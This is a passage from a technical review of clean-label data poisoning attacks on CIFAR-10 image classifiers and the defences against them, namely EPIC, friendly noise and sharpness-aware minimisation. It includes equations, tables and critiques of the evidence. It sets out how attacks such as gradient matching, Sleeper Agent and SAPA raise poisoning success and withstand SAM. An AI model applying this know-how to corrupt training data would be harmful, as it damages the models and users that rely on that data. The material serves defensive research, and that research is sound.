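The direct evidence for the claim is a set of plots by Liu and colleagues, which show how the training loss changes as an image moves along two random directions in pixel space. In the plot for a single image, the perturbation that minimises the matching loss lies in a small area of high training loss. Another plot shows a sharp peak in the loss around all the poisoned images in a victim's model. The same plot is smoother for models trained with friendly or random noise.

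A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a plane through the image along two random directions typically captures less than 3% of the length of any particular perturbation, including the attacker's. Liu and colleagues do not explain in the caption how they placed the optimised perturbation on this plane. A plane through both the clean image and the poison would have shown how the loss changes along the attacker's perturbation.

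The plots also lack a comparison with clean images. Many ordinary photographs may have equally high bumps nearby, especially if the network finds them hard to classify. Showing that poisoning causes the bumps would require the same measurement on unpoisoned images, and on the poisoned images with their perturbations replaced by random ones of equal size.

A plot of a victim's model is also hard to interpret without knowing the stage of training, and the captions don't give the epoch. Under this explanation, the loss at the poisons should be high before the model fits them and lower afterwards, although the loss close by might still rise steeply. The plot for the single image has a further problem if the weights stayed fixed while the image moved, because it then shows where the loss was already high and gives no evidence that the perturbation introduced the high loss.

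Liu and colleagues also measure how much the model's output varies near an image. They sample 10 random points within a given distance of each image and compare the predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. In the main text they report a very high standard deviation around the poisoned examples, but in the caption they describe the points as lying around "every training example", and the same words appear in the official conference supplement. If the caption is right, about 1% of the images in the figure are poisoned and the rest are clean, so the figure cannot show that the output varies more around poisoned images than around clean ones.

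Ten random points would also be a weak test of sharpness even with the groups separated. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step has almost no component along any one chosen direction, so it can easily miss a narrow valley or peak. The test also measures the model's predictions, while the argument is about its training loss and gradients. The plots and random samples are consistent with the sharp-region explanation, but they give little reason to prefer it to alternatives.

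### Only some of the poisons drive the attack

The same three researchers, Yang and colleagues, presented stronger evidence from a different experiment at a conference earlier in 2022. They tried different combinations of the 500 poisons in an attack on CIFAR-10, looking for the smallest set that was responsible for the attack. Training with only that set would still produce the misclassification, and training with only the remaining poisons would not.

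When the victim trained from scratch, about 8% of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, or roughly 40 images, were effective. The true minimum number of effective poisons could be smaller, because 500 images have far too many subsets to test them all. When the victim trained only the last layer on Bullseye Polytope poisons, about 90% were effective. Yang and colleagues attribute this large gap to the size of the gradient that a poison must imitate. Training from scratch involves a gradient over all the network's weights, while training on a frozen extractor involves a much smaller one.

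This supports the claim that only some images can become effective poisons, at least for gradient matching. The evidence for a link to sharpness is less direct, because Yang and colleagues infer it from how the gradients behave. They argue that an image with relatively smooth surroundings can be moved only part of the way towards the target's gradient, while an image near a sharp region can be moved further. A direct test would measure the sharpness around each base image before the attack and check whether it predicts which poisons are effective.

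Yang and colleagues also found that effective poisons were not the training images with the highest loss or the ones the model was least confident about, which seems at first to contradict the later claim about high loss. They tried dropping images with a loss above 1 or 2, or a confidence below 0.25 or 0.5, but these rules removed many clean images and failed to remove the effective poisons. At different points in training, effective poisons could be among the images of their own class, among those of the target's class, or at the boundary between the two.

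The findings are compatible if "high loss" means high compared with the loss nearby. In the worked example, the high-loss poison has about 17 times the clean image's loss, but with a loss of 0.51 and a confidence of 0.60, it would still pass all of those filters. A blurry or unusual clean photograph can easily have a higher loss. A defender sees only each image's current loss, not its loss before the attacker altered it, so the raised loss is little use for finding poisons.

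### Finding and dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues found that gradients were more useful than losses for identifying effective poisons. As training proceeds, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Each effective poison starts from a different photograph and follows a different path, so early in training its gradient differs from those of both the other images in its class and the other effective poisons. Ineffective poisons have gradients that are more alike, and they form larger groups.

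If two gradients each have a cosine of 0.9 with the target's gradient, their cosine with each other is at least $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$. Gradients that point in very different directions can therefore each match the target's only partly. Gradients that point the same way can still be far apart if their lengths differ, and the method that Yang and colleagues built on this finding measures distance, which depends on both length and direction.

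The method is EPIC, short for Effective Poison Identification. It looks for isolated gradients using medoids, which are actual training examples chosen to represent the others. For a chosen number $k$, the medoids $S$ are the examples that make the total distance from each example to its nearest medoid as small as possible:

$$S^* \in \arg\min_{|S|\le k} \sum_i \min_{j\in S} \big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i,\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x_j,y_j,\theta)\big\|_2$$

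Finding the exact answer takes too long on a large dataset, so EPIC builds the set one example at a time, adding whichever example improves the result most. It also uses the gradient with respect to the last layer's input in place of full gradients, which takes only slightly more computation than the loss.

The procedure runs during training:

1. The defender trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
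2. EPIC selects medoids within each labelled class, amounting to between 10% and 30% of the images.
3. It assigns every image to the nearest medoid of its class.
4. It permanently drops any medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.
5. Training continues on what is left, and EPIC repeats the selection every few epochs.

At the 10% setting on CIFAR-10, EPIC starts with 500 medoids in each class, so the average group has ten images. At 30%, the average group has only about three, and more clean images end up alone. Yang and colleagues therefore use a longer warm-up when they select more medoids.

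EPIC's shortcut gives some indirect support to the high-loss claim. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the last layer's input depends on the image only through its residual. All images of a class that have a very low loss have residuals close to zero, so their gradients are close together. In the worked example, the low-loss poison's residual is 0.03 away from the clean image's, while the high-loss poison's is 0.52 away. An image whose gradient is isolated is therefore likely to have at least a moderately raised loss. EPIC can find such an image even when many clean images have higher losses, provided that the gradients of those clean images are close to those of other images.

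In training runs of 200 epochs on gradient-matching poisons, most effective poisons had become isolated by epoch 10, and most of the rest by epoch 20. By epoch 80, the clean images had formed larger groups. Yang and colleagues used EPIC to remove the isolated images, which cut the attack's success from 45% to 1% and lowered test accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%. This result is better evidence than the loss plots because it comes from an intervention. It shows that the images driving the attack are mostly isolated, but not why they are isolated.

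Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on what dropping images does to training. They assume that the gradient cannot become small while the loss is still large, or more exactly that $\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla \bar L\|^2 \ge \mu \bar L$ for some positive $\mu$. Let $\rho$ be the largest change in the gradient's length caused by dropping images, and $G$ an upper limit on that length. After $t$ updates with step size $\alpha$,

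$$\bar{L}(\theta^t) \le (1-\alpha\mu)^t\, \bar{L}(\theta^0) + \frac{\rho\,(2G-\rho)}{2\mu}$$

The added term is small when the dropped images contribute little to the overall gradient. In the paper's measurements, the images that EPIC kept had a gradient much closer to the full dataset's than random subsets of the same size did. The bound covers only the training loss, so it does not guarantee that EPIC removes the poisons or that the attack fails.

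### Measurements from outside the original group

The papers on EPIC and on friendly noise have the same three authors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) is a separate study from Sapienza University of Rome. It covers only transfer learning with a frozen extractor, and distinguishes "real" poisons from "failed" ones, which do not poison the model when it trains on them.

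For each image, they recorded the mean and variance of the values at every batch normalisation layer, which rescales values as they pass through the network. They compared 200 poisons from each of three attacks with clean images. The poisons were altered images of ships, and the target was a frog. By this measure, the real poisons lay almost exactly among the frogs, while the failed ones overlapped with ordinary ships. Nearly all the gradient-matching poisons were real, but a considerable share of the feature-collision poisons had failed.

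The result confirms that some poisons do nothing, and it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that most can be effective when the features are frozen. It also makes a raised loss plausible in this setting, because an image labelled "ship" whose features resemble a frog's throughout the network should have a high loss until the last layer learns to classify it as a ship. But De Gaspari and colleagues measured features, not the loss or its sharpness, and their study is not evidence for or against the 8% figure for training from scratch.

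The two groups' findings on isolation are harder to reconcile. De Gaspari and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons clustered together among the frogs, whereas Yang and colleagues describe effective poisons as far apart. Both descriptions could be accurate, because De Gaspari's group measured feature statistics and Yang's group measured gradients.

A re-test of EPIC leaves open whether poisons are isolated from other images. In De Gaspari and colleagues' main setting, the victim trained a new last layer on 50 images per class, and the attacker had altered 14% of all the images. EPIC stopped every attack, but even its mildest setting reduced accuracy against gradient matching from 89.45% to 73.04%. With so few images, a clean image can easily have no close neighbour, and a defence that removes many clean images may stop an attack whether or not the poisons were isolated. De Gaspari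 and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the dataset, since Yang and colleagues had trained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

### When the poisons take effect

If training has to fit the poisons before the attack works, the attack should not succeed immediately. Liu and colleagues counted how many of their poisoned datasets produced a successful attack at each epoch, and found that the poisons needed at least a few epochs to have any effect. Test error was falling over the same period, so the model was learning ordinary features of the classes before the attack began to work. They use this interval to prepare their defence, and when the victim trains from scratch, the defence starts after five epochs.

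Yang and colleagues report a similar order of events, in which effective poisons become isolated before the model misclassifies the target. The poisons' gradients also become more similar to the target's during training. This makes sense for gradient matching, because the victim's network comes to resemble the fully trained one on which the attacker made the poisons. *MetaPoison*, by contrast, describes poisons intended to work at any stage of training.

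The delay is much shorter with a frozen extractor. Most of the effective Bullseye Polytope poisons were already isolated after one epoch, and the rest after two. The features that these poisons exploit exist before the victim starts training.

The attack may also stay reversible until late in training. In one version of EPIC, Yang and colleagues waited 30 of the 40 epochs before dropping any images, and gradient matching still succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 25% without a defence. The result does not show whether the attack had not yet taken hold in most of the runs where it would have succeeded, or whether the model lost what it had learned from the poisons once they were gone.

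It is unclear whether longer training helps the attacker. On the same 100 datasets, with a budget of 8, Yang et al. found that gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. With a budget of 16, however, He et al. found that a longer schedule reduced success. The schedules also differ in when the learning rate drops, so the number of epochs may not be the cause in either case.

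## Whether the sharpness lies in the inputs or in the weights

Liu and colleagues' explanation concerns sharpness in input space, while most research on "loss landscapes" concerns sharpness in weight space. Developers have a standard method for finding flat regions of weight space, called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). If sharpness in the weights made poisoning work, SAM should be a good defence. But when He and colleagues tried it, it did nothing against gradient matching and only modestly weakened Sleeper Agent.

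### Why one can be flat while the other is sharp

For small shifts, both kinds of sharpness depend mainly on a slope:

$$S_{\text{weight}}(\theta) \approx r\,\|\nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta)\|_2, \qquad S_{\text{input}}(x_i) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i, \theta)\|_1$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute slopes over all pixel values. Training drives the slope of the average loss in weight space towards zero, after which curvature determines how sharp the loss is around the weights. Training does not directly reduce the slope of a single image's loss in pixel space.

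Averaging can also hide sharpness. Suppose a shift in the weights raises the loss by 1 on each of 500 poisons and leaves the loss on the other 49,500 images unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.01. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that a model can look flat over a whole dataset and still be sharp on part of it.

Weight-space sharpness can change even when the model's behaviour does not. In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the output for any image. Input-space sharpness therefore stays the same, but a weight shift of fixed length now has a different effect. Some sharpness measures correct for this by scaling the shift to the size of each weight.

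The two kinds of sharpness are still related. In a single linear layer, any change $\delta$ to the input has the same effect as a change $V$ to the weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+V)\,x \quad \text{with} \quad V = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

If the loss at $x$ hardly changes under weight shifts as large as $V$, it hardly changes under $\delta$ either. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extend this idea to the last layer of a deep network. A pixel change reaches that layer through the feature extractor, which can greatly enlarge it. They conclude that flatness protects an image only within its immediate neighbourhood. They find that attacks on trained models often push images into flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

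Their measure of sharpness for a single image is $\|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. The sum is close to zero whenever the model is confident, whether or not it is right. In the earlier three-class example, the sum is 0.50 for the high-loss poison and 0.06 for the low-loss one. So a poison will tend to look flatter by this measure once the model has fitted it, even if the attack has worked.

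In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in the robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from this measure. The guarantee leaves out the slope of the loss at individual examples once the average loss has reached its minimum. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The three weight gradients then cancel, but each example's loss still has a slope. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times as much as the guarantee allows.

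Opazo found the same problem in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. When he shifted the features of 2,048 test images in the steepest direction by 0.1% of their length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature formula predicted. The slope term, which the formula omits, was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. This shows that a model with a flat average loss can have steep slopes at single images. Because the shifts were in feature space, they do not measure how sharp the loss is around the pixels of a poison.

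### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to make models more accurate on new data. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a distance $r$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\|_2 \le r} \bar{L}(\theta + v)$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it at each training step:

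1. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss on the current batch.
2. Move the weights a distance $r$ uphill, to $\theta + \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v} = r\,g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Calculate a new gradient at these shifted weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and take a normal downhill step, using the new gradient.

Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. SAM never changes the pixels, so it can flatten the loss around an image only indirectly.

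Training with SAM, which seeks flat loss in the weights, also makes a model somewhat more robust to changes in its inputs. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) attacked trained models by making small pixel changes to the test images. Accuracy under attack was 3.4% with ordinary training and 25.4% with SAM, which also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training, which shifts the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the loss, gave 52.4% to 57.5% under attack but cut accuracy on unaltered images to between 58.3% and 64.2%.

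Zhang and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem with a linear classifier. One feature was hard for an attacker to flip, and many weaker features were easy to flip. Adversarial training doubled the relative weight on the hard-to-flip feature when the attacker could shift the weaker ones by half their average size. SAM increased it by only about $\frac{2}{3}r^2$, where $r$ is the size of the weight shift, or 0.7% for $r = 0.1$.

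The pixel changes in their experiment were also much smaller than those in poisoning, with a Euclidean length of at most 32 on the 0–255 scale. A CIFAR-10 poison that changes every pixel value by the full budget of 16 has a length of about 887. SAM may therefore do little to flatten the loss at the distances where poisons lie.

### Training on poisoned data with SAM

He and colleagues tested how well existing poisons worked when the victim changed the training method. The table shows success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of images poisoned and a budget of 16. Adam is another common rule for updating the weights. Cut-Out blanks out part of each training image, and Mix-Up blends pairs of images and their labels.

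| Victim's training method | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 73.1% | 91.8% |
| Adam | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Cut-Out | 82.4% | 97.8% |
| Mix-Up | 58.4% | 69.7% |
| SAM | 74.3% | 79.9% |

In He and colleagues' main experiments, the standard errors for these two attacks were 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points. If the errors here were similar, the 1.2-point rise for gradient matching under SAM is probably noise, while the fall of almost 12 points for Sleeper Agent is probably real. Sleeper Agent still works on four out of five triggered images after that fall, so it remains a serious threat.

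One likely reason for the weak effect is that SAM does not specifically penalise a model for learning the attack. It searches for weights where the training loss is low and stays low nearby. The target image is not in the training set, so a model that misclassifies it can meet both conditions.

The result is a good argument against relying on SAM alone as a defence, at least in this setting, but it is weak evidence for or against Liu and colleagues' explanation, because He and colleagues report only attack success for these runs, not the loss around the poisoned images. The explanation predicts that the attacks would survive if SAM left the input-space peaks in place, but if SAM flattened the peaks and gradient matching still worked, that would count against it. Measuring the loss around the same poisons in models trained with and without SAM would help distinguish these cases.

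Mix-Up reduced both success rates more than SAM did. He and colleagues suggest this is because Mix-Up changes the training data so drastically. That fits an explanation based on inputs, but Cut-Out also changes the images, and both attacks succeeded more often against Cut-Out than against ordinary training. Mix-Up also changes the labels, so its effect is harder to attribute to the pixels.

### Poisons chosen for the worst nearby weights

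He and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own method, SAPA (Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack), which applies SAM's idea on the attacker's side. Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that has a low training loss on the poisoned data, find the one on which the attack works worst, and choose poisons that succeed even there. That search is infeasible, so SAPA considers only the weights near one trained model:

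$$\min_\delta \max_{\|v\|_2 \le r} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\delta) + v\big)$$

SAPA approximates the worst nearby weights by taking SAM's uphill step on the adversarial loss instead of the training loss. It then calculates the adversarial gradient at the shifted weights and optimises the poisons to match this gradient. The rest of gradient matching or Sleeper Agent stays the same. Poisons that still work after a shift in the worst direction should depend less on exactly where the victim's training run ends.

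SAPA improved both attacks in every setting below. All settings used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of images poisoned. The baselines differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a separate set of results.

| Dataset and budget | Gradient matching | With SAPA | Sleeper Agent | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% | 31.5% | 49.3% |
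| CIFAR-10, 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 90.2% | 91.6% | 58.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 62.1% | 86.8% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 11.3% | 31.6% | not reported | not reported |

The attack's success rate depends on the size of the shift, $r$. He and colleagues used $r = 0.05$ by default, which gave a success rate of about 80% for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16. A radius of 0.1 did slightly better, at 82.1%, but a radius of 0.5 gave 69.3%, worse than gradient matching without SAPA. A large shift may lead to weights that no real training run would reach.

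SAPA also searches within a single architecture, so it only partly solves the problem of not knowing the victim's architecture. When the attacker made poisons on ResNet-18 and the victim trained VGG11, SAPA raised the success of gradient matching from 42.9% to 47.6%. Using several networks to make the poisons can add to SAPA's gains. With eight networks instead of one, targeted success against ResNet-18 rose from 80.0% to 87.1%, but computing time increased tenfold.

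SAM was no more effective against gradient matching with SAPA, which succeeded 80.7% of the time against victims trained with SAM. The success rate of SAPA's version of Sleeper Agent fell from 97.1% to 85.3%. SAM and SAPA both flatten a loss over the weights, but SAM flattens the training loss and SAPA the adversarial loss, so they do not directly oppose each other.

Work on attacks against already-trained models also shows that the choice of loss matters. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured the weight-space flatness of adversarially trained models using the loss on adversarially perturbed images. Models that were flatter by this measure tended to be more robust on new images.

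### Whether poisoned models have sharper weights

Tan and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 with one trained on SAPA's hidden-trigger poisons, using a budget of 16 and poisoning 1% of the images. The two models had the same ordinary accuracy, but the poisoned one was about 4.6 times as sharp in weight space. The researchers also took a series of SAM-style steps on small batches, where individual gradients cancel less completely than over the whole dataset, and recorded the sharpness after each step. By this measure, which they devised and called directional sharpness, the poisoned model was about 60 times as sharp.

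They calculated both figures on the clean training set, so the difference does not come from including the poisoned images in the average. Poisoning had changed how the model's loss on clean images responded to shifts in the weights. This may help explain why SAM weakened the hidden-trigger attacks somewhat, although Tan and colleagues did not test that.

Other kinds of corrupted training data can also produce sharper weights. Randomly mislabelling 1% of the training images made a model about 1.5 times as sharp by the ordinary measure and 8 times as sharp by the directional one. An older backdoor attack on ResNet-18 barely changed ordinary sharpness but raised directional sharpness about fourfold. Each comparison used only one clean and one faulty model, so they don't show how much the ratios vary between training runs. None of them measured sharpness around the inputs.

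Other researchers have used SAM to find or remove backdoors. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) describes training with SAM to make poisoned examples easier to distinguish from clean ones. It also describes an earlier method, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a trained model on clean examples and shrinks the weights of the neurons responsible for the backdoor. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) adapts the sharpness-aware approach to attacks on recommender systems, where the attacker has to work with discrete data instead of pixel values.

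There appears to be no published test of SAPA against FrieNDs, Liu and colleagues' noise defence. He and colleagues tried only one dedicated defence, adversarial training, and only against attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. SAPA's poisons are designed to withstand shifts in the victim's weights, not changes to the poisons' own pixels, so its higher success rates are not evidence that it would survive noise added to the training images.

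## Friendly noise: the largest change that leaves the prediction alone

If clean-label poisons depend on small regions of high loss around particular images, a defender could break them by moving those images elsewhere in pixel space. The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so they must move every image while keeping the clean ones useful for training. FrieNDs does this with friendly noise, a fixed perturbation for each training image that is as large as possible while keeping the model's prediction nearly the same.

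### What the noise has to achieve

For each training image $x_i$, Liu and colleagues look for the noise pattern

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(p(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,p(x_i)\big) - \lambda\,\|\epsilon\|_2$$

As before, $p(x)$ is the model's list of predicted probabilities for image $x$. The first term penalises noise that changes this list, the second rewards large noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The bound $\zeta$, usually 16, limits the change to any one pixel value. Neither term uses the label, the target or a guess about the attack, so a defender can calculate the noise without knowing anything about the poisons.

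The KL divergence between a new list of probabilities $q$ and an old list $p$ is

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Noise that changes them to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) has a KL divergence of about 0.05, while noise that changes them to (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) has a KL divergence of 1.89. The first noise is still penalised slightly, even though the top class stays the same, because the divergence compares the whole list.

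### From the objective to a stored pattern

When the victim trains from scratch, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The defender trains the model for five epochs, adding only random noise to the images.
2. The defender holds the weights fixed and records the model's prediction for every training image.
3. Each image gets a starting noise pattern of random values.
4. The defender improves the patterns by gradient descent on the objective, in batches of 128 images and for 20 rounds per batch, and clamps every value to between −16 and 16.
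5. The defender stores one finished pattern per image and adds it to that image in every remaining epoch, along with fresh random noise.

The random start in step 3 is necessary because gradient descent would have no direction to follow from zero noise. With no noise, the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its slope is zero, and the length of the noise has no defined slope.

Step 4 needs about as many gradient calculations as 20 epochs of ordinary training, or a quarter of an 80-epoch run. The defender runs it only once, because the patterns don't change afterwards.

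The paper leaves some settings unclear. Its pseudocode has no clamping step and uses the same symbol for the number of training epochs and the number of noise updates, although the text gives both numbers. Liu and colleagues searched over step sizes of 10, 20, 50 and 100 and over $\lambda$ values of 1 and 10, but they do not report which values they chose or by what criterion. The criterion matters because a real defender can measure a model's accuracy but not the success of an unknown attack. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) set $\lambda$ to 1 when they reimplemented friendly noise to compare it with the different method for cleaning poisoned images that they propose in *Mendata*.

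### Why the noise collects in certain pixels

A model with ten classes leaves a lot of room for noise that hardly affects its predictions. For small noise,

$$D_{KL}\big(p(x+\epsilon)\,\|\,p(x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon, \qquad H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

where $J$ records how much each class's score changes with each pixel value. The matrix in the middle has rank at most 9, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways. With 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, there are at least 3,063 independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect on the prediction. The approximation becomes less reliable as the noise grows, and changes of 16 are not very small.

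Most of these directions mix many pixels together. The noise still ends up concentrated in some of them, and an example with only two pixels shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the noise on each pixel, with a bound of 5 and $\lambda = 1$. The model is 100 times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first:

$$\min_{|a|,|b|\le 5} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.1a^2 + 10b^2\big) - \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

| Noise $(a, b)$ | Penalty for changing the prediction | Length | Objective |
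|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| (5, 0) | 1.25 | 5 | −3.75 |
| (5, 0.1) | 1.30 | 5.001 | −3.70 |
| (5, 5) | 126.25 | 7.07 | 119.18 |

The best solutions are $a = \pm 5$ and $b = 0$, which put all of the noise into the insensitive pixel, up to the bound. Once $a$ is 5, adding 0.1 to the sensitive pixel makes the noise only 0.001 longer but raises the penalty by 0.05.

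The slopes of the objective show how gradient descent gets there. Writing $r$ for the length of the noise, they are

$$a\,\Big(0.1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad b\,\Big(10 - \frac{1}{r}\Big)$$

The noise on a pixel grows if the model's sensitivity to that pixel is below $1/r$, and shrinks if it is above. From a start at (0.1, 0.1), $1/r$ is about 7, so $a$ grows and $b$ shrinks. When $a$ reaches 5, $1/r$ has fallen to 0.2, which is still above the first pixel's sensitivity of 0.1, so without the bound $a$ would keep growing until it reached 10. For other values of $\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/r$, so a larger $\lambda$ allows noise to grow on pixels with higher sensitivity.

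Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in histograms of the noise on real images. With a bound of 32, friendly noise mostly changed certain pixels by the maximum amount and left the rest of the image unchanged. In a real network, the effect of changing one pixel also depends on how its neighbours change, so pixels don't have the fixed sensitivities they had in the example.

Liu and colleagues interpret the heavily changed areas as those the network has learned robustly. They cite earlier work finding that some meaningful regions of an image tolerate perturbations much better than others. But a model can also be insensitive to a pixel, such as one in the background, because it doesn't use that pixel, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A pixel the model doesn't use after five epochs may become useful later.

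### Why the defender waits about five epochs

A network with random weights has not yet learned which parts of an image matter. If its predictions hardly depend on the image, the KL penalty stays close to zero for almost any noise, and the term that rewards larger noise pushes the noise in most pixels towards the bound. The result would resemble ordinary random noise of the maximum size, with no less noise in the pixels that the model will later need.

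If the defence generates the noise too late, the model will already have fitted the poisons. Its predictions for them may then rely on the attacker's perturbations, so noise that preserves those predictions could preserve the perturbations' effect. Training would also have to undo what the attack had already done to the weights.

Liu and colleagues use the delay before poisons take effect, and report that as few as five epochs of training are enough to produce effective noise. They give no results for other starting times, so their experiments do not show how much the choice matters. Starting late may do less harm than the argument suggests. Yang and colleagues started dropping poisons after 30 of 40 epochs and still stopped nearly all the attacks, although removing a poison is a stronger measure than adding noise to it.

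If the victim trains only a new last layer, the defender creates the noise at the start of training. The frozen extractor already produces informative features, so the defender need not wait for them. Waiting would also be riskier, because poisons take effect much sooner with a frozen extractor.

When a model is trained from scratch, the defender makes the noise long before training ends. In an 80-epoch run, the defender fits the noise to the model's weights after epoch five, and the model then trains with that noise for another 75 epochs. The objective does not guarantee that the same noise will leave the later model's predictions unchanged.

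### When the image is already poisoned

The defender has only the altered image $x_i + \delta_i$, not the original photograph, so the optimisation searches for noise that preserves the model's prediction for the poison. This seems to help the attacker. In the earlier three-class example, the model assigned probabilities of (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) to the high-loss poison. The 0.38 on the wrong class is the error that let the poison change the target's classification, and perfect friendly noise would leave it unchanged.

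Noise that left the prediction unchanged would also leave the poison's loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the probability of the label. Friendly noise therefore cannot work by moving a poison from high loss to low loss under the current weights. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' description of the move as following a level curve of the loss.

They answer that a poison also has to match the target's gradient or features. Noise large enough to move the poison out of the sharp region where the attacker achieved this match can ruin the match without changing the prediction. The features that help the model classify the image correctly should survive, because the prediction depends on them.

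The last layer shows that such a step can exist. The poison's gradient there is $(p(x) - e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top$, and friendly noise keeps only the first factor fixed. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer. Keeping ten predicted probabilities unchanged puts nine linear conditions on those features, so they can still move in 503 independent directions. If the noise halves the overlap between the poison's features and the target's, each update on the poison moves the target's scores half as far. In the three-class example, the high-loss poison would then need about ten updates instead of five to change the target's class.

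But the defender doesn't know the target, so the objective isn't designed to reduce this overlap. The defence relies on a large change usually reducing it by accident. That is plausible if the gradient near a poison changes quickly in most directions. It is less certain for friendly noise than for random noise, because friendly noise is chosen to keep the prediction stable, and the gradient might be more stable in those directions too.

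A direct test would compare the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the target's before and after adding the noise, but Liu and colleagues do not report one. Their best evidence that the noise usually disrupts the match is that training with friendly noise alone, bounded at 32, cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 10%.

Huang and colleagues also object that the defender fits the noise to a model trained on the poisoned data, while the victim ends up with a different model, trained on the images after the noise was added. They blame this mismatch for what they consider a poor trade-off between accuracy and protection. In their tests, friendly noise alone protected about as well as plain Gaussian noise at similar accuracy, but they did not test whether the mismatch was the cause.

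The objection also fits Huang and colleagues' set-up better than the original one in FrieNDs. They treated friendly noise as a cleaning step, in which the defender trains one model, uses it to alter the data and then trains another. In FrieNDs, the same model normally continues training after the defender makes the noise, so the mismatch comes only from later changes to its weights.

### Measuring the length in other ways

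The $L_2$ norm in the objective is the ordinary Euclidean length. Liu and colleagues also tried the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the $L_\infty$ norm, which counts only the largest change. They tested each version, combined with Bernoulli noise, against gradient matching with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Norm that the objective rewards | Poison success | Test accuracy |
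|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 0% | 91.52% |
| $L_1$ | 0% | 91.50% |
| $L_\infty$ | 0% | 91.37% |

Different norms can produce different noise. In the two-pixel example, $L_\infty$ gives the same answer as $L_2$, but $L_1$ gives $a = \pm 5$ and $b = \pm 0.1$. Under $L_1$, a change to the sensitive second pixel counts in full even when the first pixel's change is already large, so the reward for adding a little noise there exceeds the penalty for changing the prediction. This agrees with the paper's remark that $L_1$ spreads smaller changes over more pixels.

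The norms also differ in how strongly they reward larger changes. If all 3,072 pixel values have changed by the same amount, the $L_1$ norm pushes each of them outwards about 55 times as hard as the $L_2$ norm does for the same $\lambda$. The $L_\infty$ norm pushes only the most-changed value, so the $L_\infty$ objective, taken literally, would drive just one pixel value to the bound.

It is therefore surprising that all three versions did equally well. Perhaps the Bernoulli noise provided most of the protection in these runs, and the friendly noise could vary a lot without affecting the result. The comparison cannot rule this out, because the attack never succeeded against any version, so no norm could do better than another at stopping it. The accuracies are also too close to separate the norms, given that Liu and colleagues report an error of 0.28 percentage points for the $L_2$ version.

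### Making the noise on a different network

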